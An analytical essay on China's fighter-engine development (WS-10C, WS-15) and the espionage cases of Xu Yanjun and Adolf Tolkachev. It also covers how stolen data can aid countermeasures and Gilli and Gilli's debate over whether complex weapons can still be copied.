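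From about September 2019, new J-20s were built with an upgraded version of the engine, the WS-10C, instead of Russian AL-31FNs, according to Janes (2021). The WS-10C produces about 14.5 tonnes of thrust. *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*, by Kadidal and Narayanan, reports that the first production J-20s had Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli's claim that China "switched back" to Russian engines for three of the four J-20s at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 is therefore probably wrong. They had written that the J-20 entered service with Chinese engines, and they took the switch as a sign that those engines were unreliable.

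### The WS-15

China always meant the WS-10C and the AL-31FN to be temporary engines for the J-20. The J-20's designers wanted it to stay supersonic without afterburners, as the F-22 can, and Russia seemed reluctant to sell China the 117S, an engine that might have made this possible. China therefore had to develop the WS-15. Chinese state television claims it produces up to 18.5 tonnes of thrust, over a quarter more than the WS-10C.

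Gilli and Gilli report that a WS-15 engine exploded during a ground test in 2015. In 2018, an anonymous source said that engineers still had not found the main cause of the engine's problems. State television promised in 2017 that J-20s would widely use the WS-15 by 2020, but South China Morning Post's *Is China's W-15 engine to power J-20 stealth fighter jet nearing completion?* notes that China missed that date.

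The later dates in the table come mainly from Military Watch Magazine, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper *Trud*, and from Kadidal and Narayanan.

| Date | Progress of the WS-15 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Explosion in a ground test |
| January 2022 | First flight in a J-20, with one WS-15 |
| March 2023 | An official at the engine maker calls it ready for mass production |
| June 2023 | First flight in a J-20 with two WS-15s |
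| 27 December 2025 | Reported first flight of a production J-20 with WS-15s |

The official was too optimistic, since no J-20 had yet flown with two of the engines. In June 2011 Collins and Erickson estimated that China would need 5 to 10 years to mass-produce first-rate engines for a fighter of this class, but it took more than 14.

Military Watch says that late in the program, China had major difficulty maintaining the quality of mass-produced single-crystal turbine blades and turbine disks made from metal powder. The magazine is usually enthusiastic about Chinese weapons, so it had little reason to invent a weakness. Chinese researchers had listed turbine casting and powder-metal disks among their industry's weak points by 2011, when American engineers had been writing about such disks for 35 years. China seems to have spent much of the intervening time learning to make parts whose basic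 principles were already public.

### Engines at the end of 2026

Chinese fighters no longer depend on Russia for new engines, with the possible exception of some carrier aircraft.

| Aircraft | Engines |
|---|---|
| Early J-20 | Russian AL-31FN |
| J-20 built from about 2019 | Chinese WS-10C |
| Newest J-20A | Chinese WS-15 on at least some |
| J-35 | Chinese, but not officially identified |
| J-15T carrier fighter | Changing from Russian AL-31F to Chinese WS-10 |

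Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) describes pictures released on 24 January of a J-20A in yellow primer, which usually means an aircraft has just left the production line. Soon afterwards, the state news agency Xinhua showed at least three in the same primer but called them prototypes, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). The two J-20As identified at the rehearsal for December's Zhuhai air show had the older engine. The WS-15 is evidently in production, but there is no good public evidence of how many frontline aircraft have it.

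Observers generally think the J-35 uses the WS-21, a smaller engine than the WS-10, and that the more powerful WS-19 will replace the WS-21. China has not confirmed either claim. The Y-20 transport is also changing engines. Kadidal and Narayanan, in *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service*, describe one in military colors with four WS-20s. The newer Y-20B was due to go on display for the first time at Zhuhai, according to China Military Online's *Sneak Peek at Cutting-edge Equipment at Airshow China* (2026).

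China doesn't publish failure rates for any of these engines. The best public evidence that the WS-10 has become reliable is that China uses it in aircraft where a failure would be especially dangerous. The J-10 has only one engine, so its pilot may have to eject if it stops. UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines*, relaying the South China Morning Post, says newer J-10s have Chinese engines. It also describes a J-15T photographed at Zhuhai with two WS-10s, although a new J-15T shown on television in 2025 still had Russian engines. The J-15T flies from carriers, so its engines have to survive catapult launches, hard landings and salt air. China is unlikely to have put the WS-10 in these aircraft if it still failed after 30 hours, although it may need overhauling more often than an American engine.

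Much less is known about the WS-15. In February 2026, il Giornale's *Ecco il "nuovo cuore" dei caccia cinesi* reported a warning from two Chinese military analysts, Song Zhongping and Fu Qianshao, that it would take years of testing to balance the engine's fuel consumption, its reliability and the strain it puts on the airframe. Chinese commentators usually praise their country's weapons, so this warning is worth taking seriously.

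### Xu Yanjun and the engineer from Cincinnati

Chinese intelligence officers have sought both files and people who know how to make engines. The clearest case is Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. American prosecutors said that from at least 2013 he used false names to approach experts at Western aviation companies and invite them to China, often to lecture at a university.

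One of his targets was an engineer at GE Aviation, near Cincinnati. GE had learned to make the large fan blades at the front of airliner engines, and the casing around them, from carbon-fiber composites, which are lighter than metal. Prosecutors said no other company had managed to duplicate GE's design. In 2017 the engineer gave a talk in Nanjing, and his hosts paid his travel expenses and a fee. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to cooperate.

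Xu then asked the engineer about the specifications and design process, and sent technical questions about manufacturing the blades and casing. He also wanted a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and hoped the engineer would bring the computer to a meeting in Europe. Su Bin had worked from similar lists of Boeing's files. Besides providing files, the engineer could have explained which steps mattered and what had gone wrong when GE tried something else.

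Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he arrived for the meeting. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Prosecutors also said two Chinese employees of a French engine maker had planted malicious software for him on a visiting colleague's laptop.

The case shows what Chinese intelligence wanted but does not help explain the WS-15. GE's composite blades work in cool air at the front of an airliner engine, while China's main difficulties with fighter engines were in the hot turbine. Xu also probably got little from the engineer, who was working with the FBI by the time Xu asked for the most valuable material.

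### What the Russian engines saved

Buying Russian engines let China field fighters before its own engines, the hardest part of the aircraft, were ready. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about two years before the first J-20s with WS-10C engines appeared and more than eight years before the first production aircraft with WS-15s reportedly flew.

If China had insisted on the WS-15, the J-20 would have been at least eight years late. The engine purchases probably saved less time than that, because without them China might have worked on engines sooner or settled for an early WS-10. But even two years, the wait for the WS-10C, would be more than the year or so that stolen data plausibly saved on the J-20. As with the Y-20, the purchases also made stolen airframe data more useful.

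Egypt's experience in the 1960s shows what can happen without a reliable engine supplier. According to Sirrs, Egypt planned its HA-300 fighter, which it abandoned in 1969, around the British Orpheus 703 engine, but production of the engine ended before the prototypes were complete. Egypt was already trying to develop its own engine. It had hired the Austrian designer Ferdinand Brandner, who brought some 250 German and Austrian specialists, and India agreed to share the costs. The team ran the engine on the ground in 1963, but technical problems eventually ended its development.

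Dependence on Russia also caused problems. The FC-1, a light fighter that China sold to Pakistan, used the same engine as Russia's MiG-29 but was much cheaper, and Russia delayed the sale before agreeing to it. Russian maintenance support was often slow, and manuals were sometimes missing. Chinese pilots also had to fly underpowered aircraft. Gilli and Gilli write that the J-15 could take off from a carrier's ski-jump with only half its fuel or just four missiles.

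China has since used its own older engines in the same way. Chengdu flew the first J-20A prototype with WS-10Cs and the next with WS-15s, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023). This let Chengdu begin testing the new airframe before it had to rely on the new engine.

### Theft, purchase or testing

China has closed much of its gap with the United States in fighter engines. The WS-10, which Collins and Erickson considered comparable on paper to the F100, was in series production by 2010, about 35 years after the F100 entered service. The WS-15, which is at least meant to match the F-22's F119 engine, reached production about 20 years after the F-22 became operational. This comparison probably understates China's lag, because the F119 has a long service record and the WS-15 has almost none.

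Theft doesn't seem to be the main reason for the WS-15's progress. The NSA slides that list stolen F-35 engine schematics date from 2011, so if the WS-15's designers had those schematics, they did not prevent the explosion in 2015 or provide fixes for the problems that followed. The schematics could still have helped with the engine's layout or cooling. Nobody has published a detail of the WS-15 that could only have come from an American engine.

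China learned more visibly from engines it had bought. A Chinese repair plant reportedly extended the life of the AL-31F from 900 hours to 1,500, presumably after seeing which parts wore out first and why. Technicians could use that knowledge on the WS-10. Chinese staff also practiced overhauling modern engines at joint ventures with Western companies, such as an airliner engine repair shop in Zhuhai half-owned by Germany's MTU.

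China also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines from 2010 to 2015, according to Gilli and Gilli. In 2011 AVIC planned to spend only about $1.5 billion on jet engine research over five years, so the larger figure probably includes factories and other government money, or the budget grew enormously. Some of the money apparently went to improving suppliers' production methods, which were the WS-10's main weakness. In 2016 China brought its engine makers together in a separate company.

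Purchased engines and China's own testing therefore explain most of the progress better than theft does. Stolen schematics might still have shortened the WS-15's development by a year or two, which would have given China the more powerful J-20A that much earlier. They would not have brought the original J-20 into service any sooner, because it was already flying with Russian engines.

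## Stolen data used to defeat a weapon instead of copying it

A country that cannot cast the turbine blades of an American fighter engine may still be able to use a stolen schematic of the engine to build a countermeasure, which is a system or tactic to detect, jam or defeat a particular weapon. Its air defense engineers could work out from which direction the engine's hot parts are easiest to see, and aim infrared sensors accordingly. In the best-documented case, the engineer Adolf Tolkachev gave Soviet radar secrets to the CIA, and the U.S. Air Force estimated that the secrets had saved it about $2 billion.

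### Why a countermeasure takes less industry

A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, which measures the strength of its echo. If an aircraft returns 16 times as much energy from the side as from the front, a radar facing its side can detect it from twice as far away. A commander with stolen measurements of the echo could move radars he already owns to places where they would face the aircraft's flanks, without needing a factory that could make its coatings.

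A stealth aircraft's radar echo depends as much on frequency as on angle. Radars that guide missiles mostly use waves a few centimeters long, and designers shape and coat stealth fighters mainly against those. Waves a meter or more long are close to the size of a tail fin or wingtip, so these parts reflect them strongly however they are angled, and thin coatings absorb little of the energy. A designer who knew the frequencies at which a particular aircraft's echo rises could build a radar that uses them.

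Serbia had no stealth industry and could not have copied the American F-117, but its air defenses shot one down in 1999. The Serbian crew found the aircraft with an old Soviet radar that used meter-long waves, then hit it at short range with a missile designed around 1960. The Americans had been flying predictable routes, which helped the crew. There is no public evidence that the Serbs had stolen design data.

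Stolen data can also help a rival jam a radar. A radar measures distance by timing the echo, so a jammer that returns a copy of the pulse ten microseconds late can make an aircraft seem 1.5 kilometers farther away than it is. Radar designers guard against this by changing the frequency from pulse to pulse and rejecting echoes that don't fit the expected pattern. A rival that has stolen the exact frequencies and timing of the pulses, along with the rules for rejecting false echoes, knows what a convincing fake has to look like. Building the jammer still takes a capable electronics industry, but not one that could build the radar. Some stolen data can be used without building anything. For example, pilots who learn that a radar loses targets below a certain height can fly lower.

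Other countermeasures need a lot of machinery. The Soviets learned from John Walker how easily the Americans could follow their submarines, but they still had to build quieter submarines.

### What Tolkachev gave the CIA

Tolkachev was a leading systems designer at a Moscow radar institute. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a retired CIA officer's account that draws on the agency's files, reports that Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a gas station in January 1977. The CIA suspected a trap and put him off for more than a year. In February 1978 the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, which Tolkachev was offering. A CIA officer finally met him on New Year's Day 1979 and took away 91 pages of notes with formulas, diagrams and exact specifications.

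Over the next six years Tolkachev met CIA officers more than 20 times. He carried secret documents home under his coat at lunchtime, photographed them while his family was out and returned them in the afternoon. In June 1980 he handed over almost 200 rolls of film at a single meeting.

Tolkachev's material covered radars, the systems that aim a fighter's weapons, and missiles. *'Billion Dollar Spy' Is the Real Story of the Only Russian Agent* (2025) lists four types of air-to-air missile, the long-range S-300 air defense system, and the MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters. He also supplied test results on how well Soviet fighter radars resisted jamming, which the CIA had wanted for years and could not get from satellites or intercepted signals. The Washington Post's *How a ‘billion dollar spy’ stole Soviet secrets* (2015) reported that he twice handed over circuit boards from radar projects.

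Much of this reached the Americans before the weapons were fully operational. Normally they would have had to wait until the Soviets deployed a new radar, then record its signals from a distance and infer how it worked. The CIA wrote in an internal evaluation in March 1980 that it had never before obtained such detail on Soviet surface-to-air missiles until years after their deployment. With Tolkachev's documents, American engineers could start on a countermeasure while the Soviets were still testing the weapon.

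Tolkachev's information also changed at least one American program. According to a December 1979 Defense Department memorandum cited by Royden, his reports led the Air Force to completely change course on the electronics for a new fighter, a project worth millions of dollars. The Washington Post describes a "180-degree turnabout" in a $70 million radar, which may be the same project. Neither account names the aircraft. In September 1980 the department credited Tolkachev with helping to shape billions of dollars of research. That figure measures the research his information influenced, and the savings could have been far smaller.

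Stolen data of this kind is most useful while the victim does not know about the loss. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American experts could examine it. Tolkachev heard on American radio that the Soviets would have to spend $3 billion to re-equip their MiG-25s as a result, and he had already given the CIA information on the new equipment. He also asked the CIA for a poison pill, partly so that the KGB could not make him reveal how much he had passed on.

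The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985, according to CIA's *Adolf Tolkachev* (2008), and the Soviet Union executed him the following year. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, and Edward Lee Howard, an officer the agency had dismissed, had both betrayed him. An internal memorandum had estimated in 1980 that even if the Soviets discovered the leak, his information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years, because they would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements. If that was right, some of it was still useful in 1993, eight years after his arrest. A Pentagon task force kept working through the material until about 1990.

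### The Air Force's $2 billion

When the CIA asked the Air Force how much Tolkachev had saved it in research and development, the Air Force answered "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion". The figure comes from *The Billion Dollar Spy*, a 2015 book by the journalist David Hoffman, and Dujmovic (2016) cites it in a review of the same title in the CIA's journal. Royden does not give this figure.

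Sources disagree about the date of the estimate. Government Executive's *The True Story of the Soviet Engineer Who Became a Spy* (2015) puts it in 1979, while Dujmovic gives mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. Mid-1980 is the most likely. The Washington Post says the Air Force made its estimate before anyone had looked at 179 rolls of film, probably the batch of almost 200 that Tolkachev delivered in June 1980. If so, the estimate leaves out his largest delivery and everything he supplied in the next four and a half years.

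The amount also varies between accounts. One published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, credits him with saving more than a billion dollars in procurement. Procurement covers buying weapons but not developing them, so the two figures may measure different things.

Military officials told a CIA seminar in May 1979 that Tolkachev's data had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". Evaluations quoted by The Washington Post put the saving on American countermeasures at 18 months or more, and as much as five years for one system. These are large savings from one engineer's papers, but they refer to research time, so a countermeasure might still have reached the squadrons on the original date if the aircraft meant to carry it was late.

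The people who made these estimates had the stolen documents and knew what their own programs cost, so they were better placed to judge the documents' value than anyone outside China is to judge the value of the F-35 files. They also had a reason to be generous, because the Air Force wanted the documents to keep coming and had nothing to lose by praising them. The wording suggests a rough judgment, not an audit. By the two sides' own figures, one engineer in Moscow saved the United States about as much in a year or two as the whole Soviet collection effort saved in research between 1976 and 1980.

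False data would have made all of this useless or even harmful. A copied engine that doesn't work will fail on the test stand, but an air force might not discover until a war that its jammers were designed to counter a made-up waveform. The Americans knew the danger, since they would soon be planting misleading information about their own stealth aircraft. In the AFCEA account, a scientist who watched the process recalls that a team of experts had to vet Tolkachev's material before defense planners could use it.

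Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that the Tolkachev case was a KGB deception. He claimed, among other things, that Tolkachev worked too far from home to go back at lunchtime and photograph documents. Dujmovic calls the theory speculative and says that Hoffman, who had lived in Moscow, showed that the trip was easy. The better evidence against Fischer is that Tolkachev's early reports fully matched what the Americans already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. A deception could include true material to win trust, but the KGB would have had to give away a great deal of it.

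Combat results are only weak evidence of how much Tolkachev's data helped. Dujmovic cites Hoffman's point that U.S. Air Force fighters beat Iraq's Soviet-built MiGs 39 to zero in 1991, or 48 to zero including later fighting in the Balkans. Both men treat Tolkachev as one cause among many. American pilots were much better trained than Iraqi pilots and had radar aircraft directing them, and Iraq flew export models that were often less capable than the Soviet originals. The score also excludes the U.S. Navy, which lost an F/A-18, probably to an Iraqi MiG-25. The Air Force would very likely have won without Tolkachev's help, perhaps with some losses.

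### Chinese sensors against American stealth

China has worked on detecting American stealth aircraft for as long as it has worked on building its own. Its companies advertise several kinds of anti-stealth sensors at air shows.

| Sensor | How it works | What its makers or Chinese media claim |
|---|---|---|
| Long-wave radars such as the JY-27A and JY-26 | Use wavelengths that stealth shaping handles poorly | Long-range detection of stealth fighters; the JY-26 tracked F-22s near South Korea |
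| Passive receivers | Pick up the aircraft's own transmissions, or reflections of radio and television broadcasts | Detection without giving away the receiver's position |
| Infrared sensors such as the EORD-31 | Look for heat from the engines and skin | Detection of an F-22 at about 110 kilometers |
| Quantum radar | Is supposed to pick out very faint echoes using the quantum properties of light | Detection of a target at 100 kilometers in a 2016 test |

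The long-wave radars are the most credible, because the physics is well established. The claim that the JY-26 tracked an F-22 near South Korea is weaker than it sounds, because the radar may have been tracking reflectors. F-22s usually carry these small devices on peacetime flights to enlarge their radar echo, partly so that nobody can measure the real one.

Detecting an aircraft is also easier than hitting it. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A radar with a wavelength of 1.5 meters and an antenna 10 meters wide has a beam of about 0.15 radians, which is 30 kilometers across at a distance of 200 kilometers. Operators can locate an aircraft more precisely than the width of the beam, but usually not precisely enough to guide a missile all the way to it. They could use the long-wave radar to send fighters to the right area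 or to aim a more precise radar. China would need to combine reports from many radars quickly while under attack, and it has never publicly shown that it can do this against an aircraft trying to stay hidden.

An infrared sensor's range depends heavily on the weather, the target's speed and whether the sensor is behind the target, so a single figure of 110 kilometers is of little use. Few physicists outside China think quantum radar could work at useful ranges with current technology.

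Nothing public ties any of these sensors to stolen data. Chinese engineers did not need stolen data to choose long-wave radar, because Soviet forces used it before stealth existed and textbooks describe its advantage against stealth aircraft. Stolen files would be more useful for details, such as the frequency at which an F-35's echo is strongest or the angle from which its heat is most visible. The edge treatments and heat maps taken from the F-35 program could have supplied some of these details.

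### Why outsiders may never see the gain

Stolen data is harder to recognize in a countermeasure than in a suspected Chinese copy of the F-35, which people can compare with the original in photographs. In a countermeasure, stolen measurements might appear only in a radar's software, in where the radar is stationed or in what pilots learn in a classified briefing. Even someone with a complete Chinese radar would have trouble recognizing a setting that came from stolen F-35 data without knowing how the F-35's echo varies with frequency, which the United States keeps secret.

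The thief has a strong reason to hide a countermeasure until a war. If the victim learns that an enemy can jam a radar, it can change the radar's waveforms, sometimes just by updating the software. The victim has fewer options with a stealth aircraft, because it can replace a coating but cannot easily alter the shape of a wing. Stolen data on an airframe could therefore stay useful for decades, and China would have no reason to show in peacetime what it had learned.

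The estimate that stolen data saved China either about a year or no time on the J-20 therefore covers only the data's use in building aircraft. The same files could also have helped China detect the F-35, which would not change the design of any Chinese aircraft. If Chinese engineers had learned from them that the F-35's echo was twice as strong at some frequency or angle as they had assumed, their radars would detect it from about 19 percent farther away. Each radar would then cover about 41 percent more area, so China could watch the same airspace with about 30 percent fewer radars.

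## Whether complex weapons can still be copied

Soviet engineers took a B-29 apart and had a copy flying 23 months after Stalin ordered one. More than 20 years after the United States put the F-22 into service, no foreign fighter has clearly matched it, even though hackers have stolen large amounts of American stealth data. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons, which they say leaves little to gain from stealing drawings.

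Gilli and Gilli's 2019 article challenged the assumption, held by many scholars of international relations, that the "advantage of backwardness" applies to weapons. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron used this phrase to mean that a country that develops late can copy what others paid to invent. Kenneth Waltz, for example, expected the great powers' weapons to end up looking much the same. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a rising power can't turn new wealth into first-rate weapons as quickly as these scholars thought. Robert Farley, who debated the J-20 with them, called the implications "huge" in *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019).

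### More parts and more code

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying is faster and cheaper than inventing only if the copying country can get the necessary laboratories, factories and skills without much trouble and the inventor's know-how reaches it fairly soon. They think both conditions held around 1900 and that complexity has since made both much less likely.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Every new part can interfere with the parts already there, and a thousand times as many parts makes about a million times as many pairs. The difficulty has grown much less than that, because most pairs never come near each other, partly because designers divide an aircraft into sections.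 But small mismatches still matter. Mauro Gilli told The Diplomat that a perfect component may resist corrosion less well because of the component next to it. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar echo.

Civilian companies could once switch to making weapons quickly. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. In the 1930s, Germany took three years to go from having no significant aircraft industry to having one of the best. Gilli and Gilli argue that this no longer works, because weapons now need skills and equipment with few civilian uses. The hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience, and shipyard workers need six to eight years to get within 10 percent of their peak productivity.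 In The Washington Post, the brothers also cite test facilities such as the McKinley Climatic Laboratory, where the U.S. Air Force exposes aircraft to extreme heat and cold.

Farley accepted much of this for stealth aircraft, but he objected in The Diplomat that many important weapons are easier to build. He wrote that many industrialized countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles, and that whether they do depends more on their priorities and international norms than on their technical ability. He also thought China had mastered precision-guided weapons better than stealth, because precision-guided weapons mostly combine existing technologies. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies much better to fighters, submarines and jet engines than to the missiles China would fire at American ships and bases.

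A country that steals a design can also buy the equipment it can't make. Gilli and Gilli cite the Soviet Union, which had stolen information on quieter submarine propellers but couldn't use it because Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough. But the Soviets then bought suitable machines from Japan and Norway. Farley complained that the article left out export controls and barely covered the arms trade, which he thought might spread technology better than hacking does. China's experience with Russian engines supports his point. China might have closed the gap sooner if foreign suppliers had been free to sell it everything it wanted, so export controls may have caused some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity.

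Japan's F-2 fighter is better evidence for their argument. Japan was rich and technically advanced, and it had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It developed the F-2 from the F-16 with American help, yet according to a scholar they quote, the result was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Other factors could also explain this outcome. Japan built fewer than 100 F-2s, which made each one expensive, and the United States withheld the F-16's flight control code.

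### What the drawings leave out

Gilli and Gilli also argue that as weapons have become more complex, more of the know-how behind them has become tacit, so the final drawings often don't show why engineers chose a design or what else they had tried. They quote a line by Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may also be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to anyone who wasn't there. Computers don't remove the need for experience. When the American F/A-18 fighter developed a problem that computer models hadn't predicted, its maker had to test the aircraft extensively on the ground and in the air to find a solution.

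No single engineer holds all of this knowledge any more. Kelly Johnson, the celebrated head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, which designed several secret aircraft, thought the strangely shaped F-117 would never fly. It flew because other people had spent decades developing flight control software. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs could describe a whole atomic bomb, but Gilli and Gilli conclude that an engineer who defected today could supply only a fraction of what a copier needs.

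That is a better argument against relying on defectors than against hacking. A hacker can copy the files of hundreds of engineers at several companies, including test reports and e-mails about what went wrong. Such reports and e-mails don't replace experience, but they can contain some of the reasoning that the drawings leave out.

The slow spread of stealth suggests that published principles aren't enough either. A Soviet physicist explained in a scientific journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and American professors have published on stealth since the 1980s. Yet in 2019, 30 years after the first American stealth bomber, Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that no other country had fielded one. Lack of know-how is only part of the reason, because few countries could afford a stealth bomber and even fewer needed one.

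### Fogbank and restarting the F-22

The United States sometimes struggles to copy its own weapons. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, a warhead material that Americans had to learn to make again.

The brothers say in their article that relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million, but in The Washington Post they put the cost at $69 million. The lower figure matches the Government Accountability Office's audit *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The higher one may include later spending or other costs. They also write that the Navy did the work, but the agency responsible was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, and the Navy was waiting for the warheads.

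GAO found that the NNSA had known Fogbank might cause trouble and had planned for it, but had not carried out the plan effectively. The NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued that GAO's report showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought the agency had managed Fogbank badly.

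Both explanations can be right. The NNSA would have had less need of a plan if it had kept people who could make Fogbank, and it might have avoided most of the delay if it had followed the plan. Recovering the know-how took years but delayed the first warhead by only about a year, because much of the work took place before the material was needed. A foreign thief would probably have had a harder time, since the Americans had old warheads to examine and some records. But Fogbank is weak evidence that missing know-how can stop a well-funded program.

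Gilli and Gilli use the F-22 to make a similar argument. The United States stopped building it in 2011, and a study for the Air Force later estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. They treat this as the hardest test of their theory because the country trying to copy the F-22 would be the one that designed it, and would have every drawing and many of the people who worked on it.

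The $10 billion works out at about $52 million for each of the 194 aircraft. Some of it would have gone toward finding new suppliers, replacing parts that nobody makes any more and training workers, which any company has to do when it reopens a production line after several years, rather than toward recovering lost know-how. The estimate also covers restarting production, not developing the aircraft again. It shows that a country with complete designs would still have to spend a lot, though the designs might save it some money.

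### Germany and the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying has become harder by comparing China's pursuit of the F-22 with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that entered service in 1906. *Dreadnought* carried many more heavy guns than earlier battleships and used steam turbines to go faster, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Gilli and Gilli say Germany copied it in three to five years.

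They chose these countries because China seemed to have the easier task. Germany's navy had to compete with the army for money, and its leader, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, held back research on turbines and long-range gunnery. China's economy grew much faster, and China also had foreign investment, purchased technology and stolen files.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon to match | *Dreadnought*, in service 1906 | F-22, in service 2005 |
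| Economic growth | 88 percent, 1890–1916 | 3,092 percent, 1991–2017 |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| First comparable weapon in service | 1909 | 2017 |
| Quality, according to Gilli and Gilli | Equal or better by the First World War | Still inferior in 2019 |

China's first J-20s had stopgap engines, and Germany's first big-gun battleships similarly had piston engines, because the German navy had neglected turbines. Germany's first battleships with turbines entered service in 1912, six years after *Dreadnought*. Germany was still much quicker than China, but not quite as quick as "three to five years" suggests.

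Britain had also needed only about two years to design and build *Dreadnought*, while the Americans took about 20 years over the F-22. New weapons of all kinds take longer to develop now, so copies probably do too. To find out whether copying saves time, we have to compare the copier with the inventor, and Germany took longer than Britain to produce its first big-gun battleship. Gilli and Gilli could fairly answer that *Dreadnought* drew on five decades of British experience, which Germany had largely caught up with by 1914, but the F-22 also drew on decades of American experience.

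Farley objected in The Diplomat that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship first, but built theirs more slowly. If he is right, Germany may have caught up quickly because *Dreadnought* was easy to copy, not because weapons in general were simpler then.

The brothers replied, also in The Diplomat, that much of *Dreadnought*'s technology was still new. The steam turbine, invented in 1884, didn't reach warships until the late 1890s, and the Royal Navy was still choosing between systems for aiming its guns in 1913. They added that the F-22 could also count as a rearrangement of existing technology, since it improved on stealth, engines and sensors that the United States already had. For example, the F-117 had the radar echo of a golf ball, and the F-22 that of a metal marble.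 Their reply answers Farley's point about the two weapons fairly well, but it doesn't address a larger difference between the two countries.

Germany already led the world in some of the industries it needed. The steel company Krupp made six-inch armor about as strong as eight-inch British plate, and Germany's chemical industry helped it make better propellant for its guns. China had no comparable head start when it began work on the J-20, so it would probably have needed longer than Germany even if weapons had become no more complex. Gilli and Gilli describe both countries as fairly inexperienced in the weapon they wanted to copy, and they argue that Germany could draw on its civilian industry in a way that modern countries can't. But China had no advanced civilian aircraft industry in the late 1990s, so its struggles don't test that claim. Japan is a better test because it had more advanced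 industry when it built the F-2.

### Almost there

China has put a great deal of effort into using the technology it acquires. *Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis, 2015), a master's thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, draws on work by Jon Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung on how China acquires, absorbs and applies foreign technology. Cheung calls the four steps in this process introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. In the case of a radar-absorbing coating, someone would first have to steal and translate a report on it, and chemists would have to work out what the recipe does. A factory would then have to learn to make the coating reliably, and engineers would have to adapt it to a Chinese aircraft. If the factory failed, even a good report would be of little use.

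More than 50,000 people at 400 research centers work on this effort, according to the thesis. That number doesn't measure how well they do it, but it does mean that designers aren't left to make sense of stolen files alone. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the American government, similarly reports that the Chinese military devotes most of its technical effort to using inventions from elsewhere. It describes reverse engineering, purchases and theft as parts of one strategy, along with closer links between civilian and military industry. A country with such a system can meet some of the requirements on Gilli and Gilli's list, though it still needs time to gain experience.

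Gilli and Gilli concede in The Washington Post that theft helps most when a country is "almost there". If an engine factory can already cast turbine blades but scraps half of them, a stolen casting schedule might save it months of trial and error. A factory that has never cast such a blade would learn much less from the same document.

This concession makes their argument more convincing but also limits it. According to the article's summary, imitation "no longer saves time or money". In the article itself, Gilli and Gilli make the milder claim that rising powers can't easily copy foreign technology and catch up "at a fraction of the cost" and time. If theft helps most when a country is nearly able to do the work itself, it should become more useful to China as Chinese industry improves. Glitz and Meyersson's results for East Germany are consistent with this pattern.

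In 2019, Mauro Gilli pointed out to Gady that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Chinese factories now make engines for almost all new Chinese fighters. China's long struggle with the WS-15 engine fits the brothers' view that money can't replace experience, and they never claimed that China would fail forever. But they were describing a country that still lacked much of what it needed to use stolen data, so their conclusion about the J-20 may not hold for the next Chinese fighter.

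The political scientist Michael Horowitz also criticized Gilli and Gilli, who had quoted him as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and as warning that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the fall 2019 issue of *International Security*, which also carried a reply from Gilli and Gilli. The quoted views don't necessarily conflict with Gilli and Gilli's own, since a country may be able to copy a particular sensor or air intake quite easily and still need 20 years to build a fighter that uses it well.

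Andrea Gilli made a similar distinction when Gady asked about 3D printing. He thought printers might make some components easier to reproduce, but not the hardest ones. A printed copy of an American part might also cause unexpected problems in an aircraft otherwise made of Chinese parts.

### Good enough in large numbers

China might not need a fighter as good as the F-22. Well before the Gillis' article, Christensen argued in *Posing Problems without Catching Up* that China could pose a serious challenge to the United States in East Asia without matching its overall military power or technology. Fighters that are worse than American ones can still be dangerous if China has enough of them, especially near its own coast.

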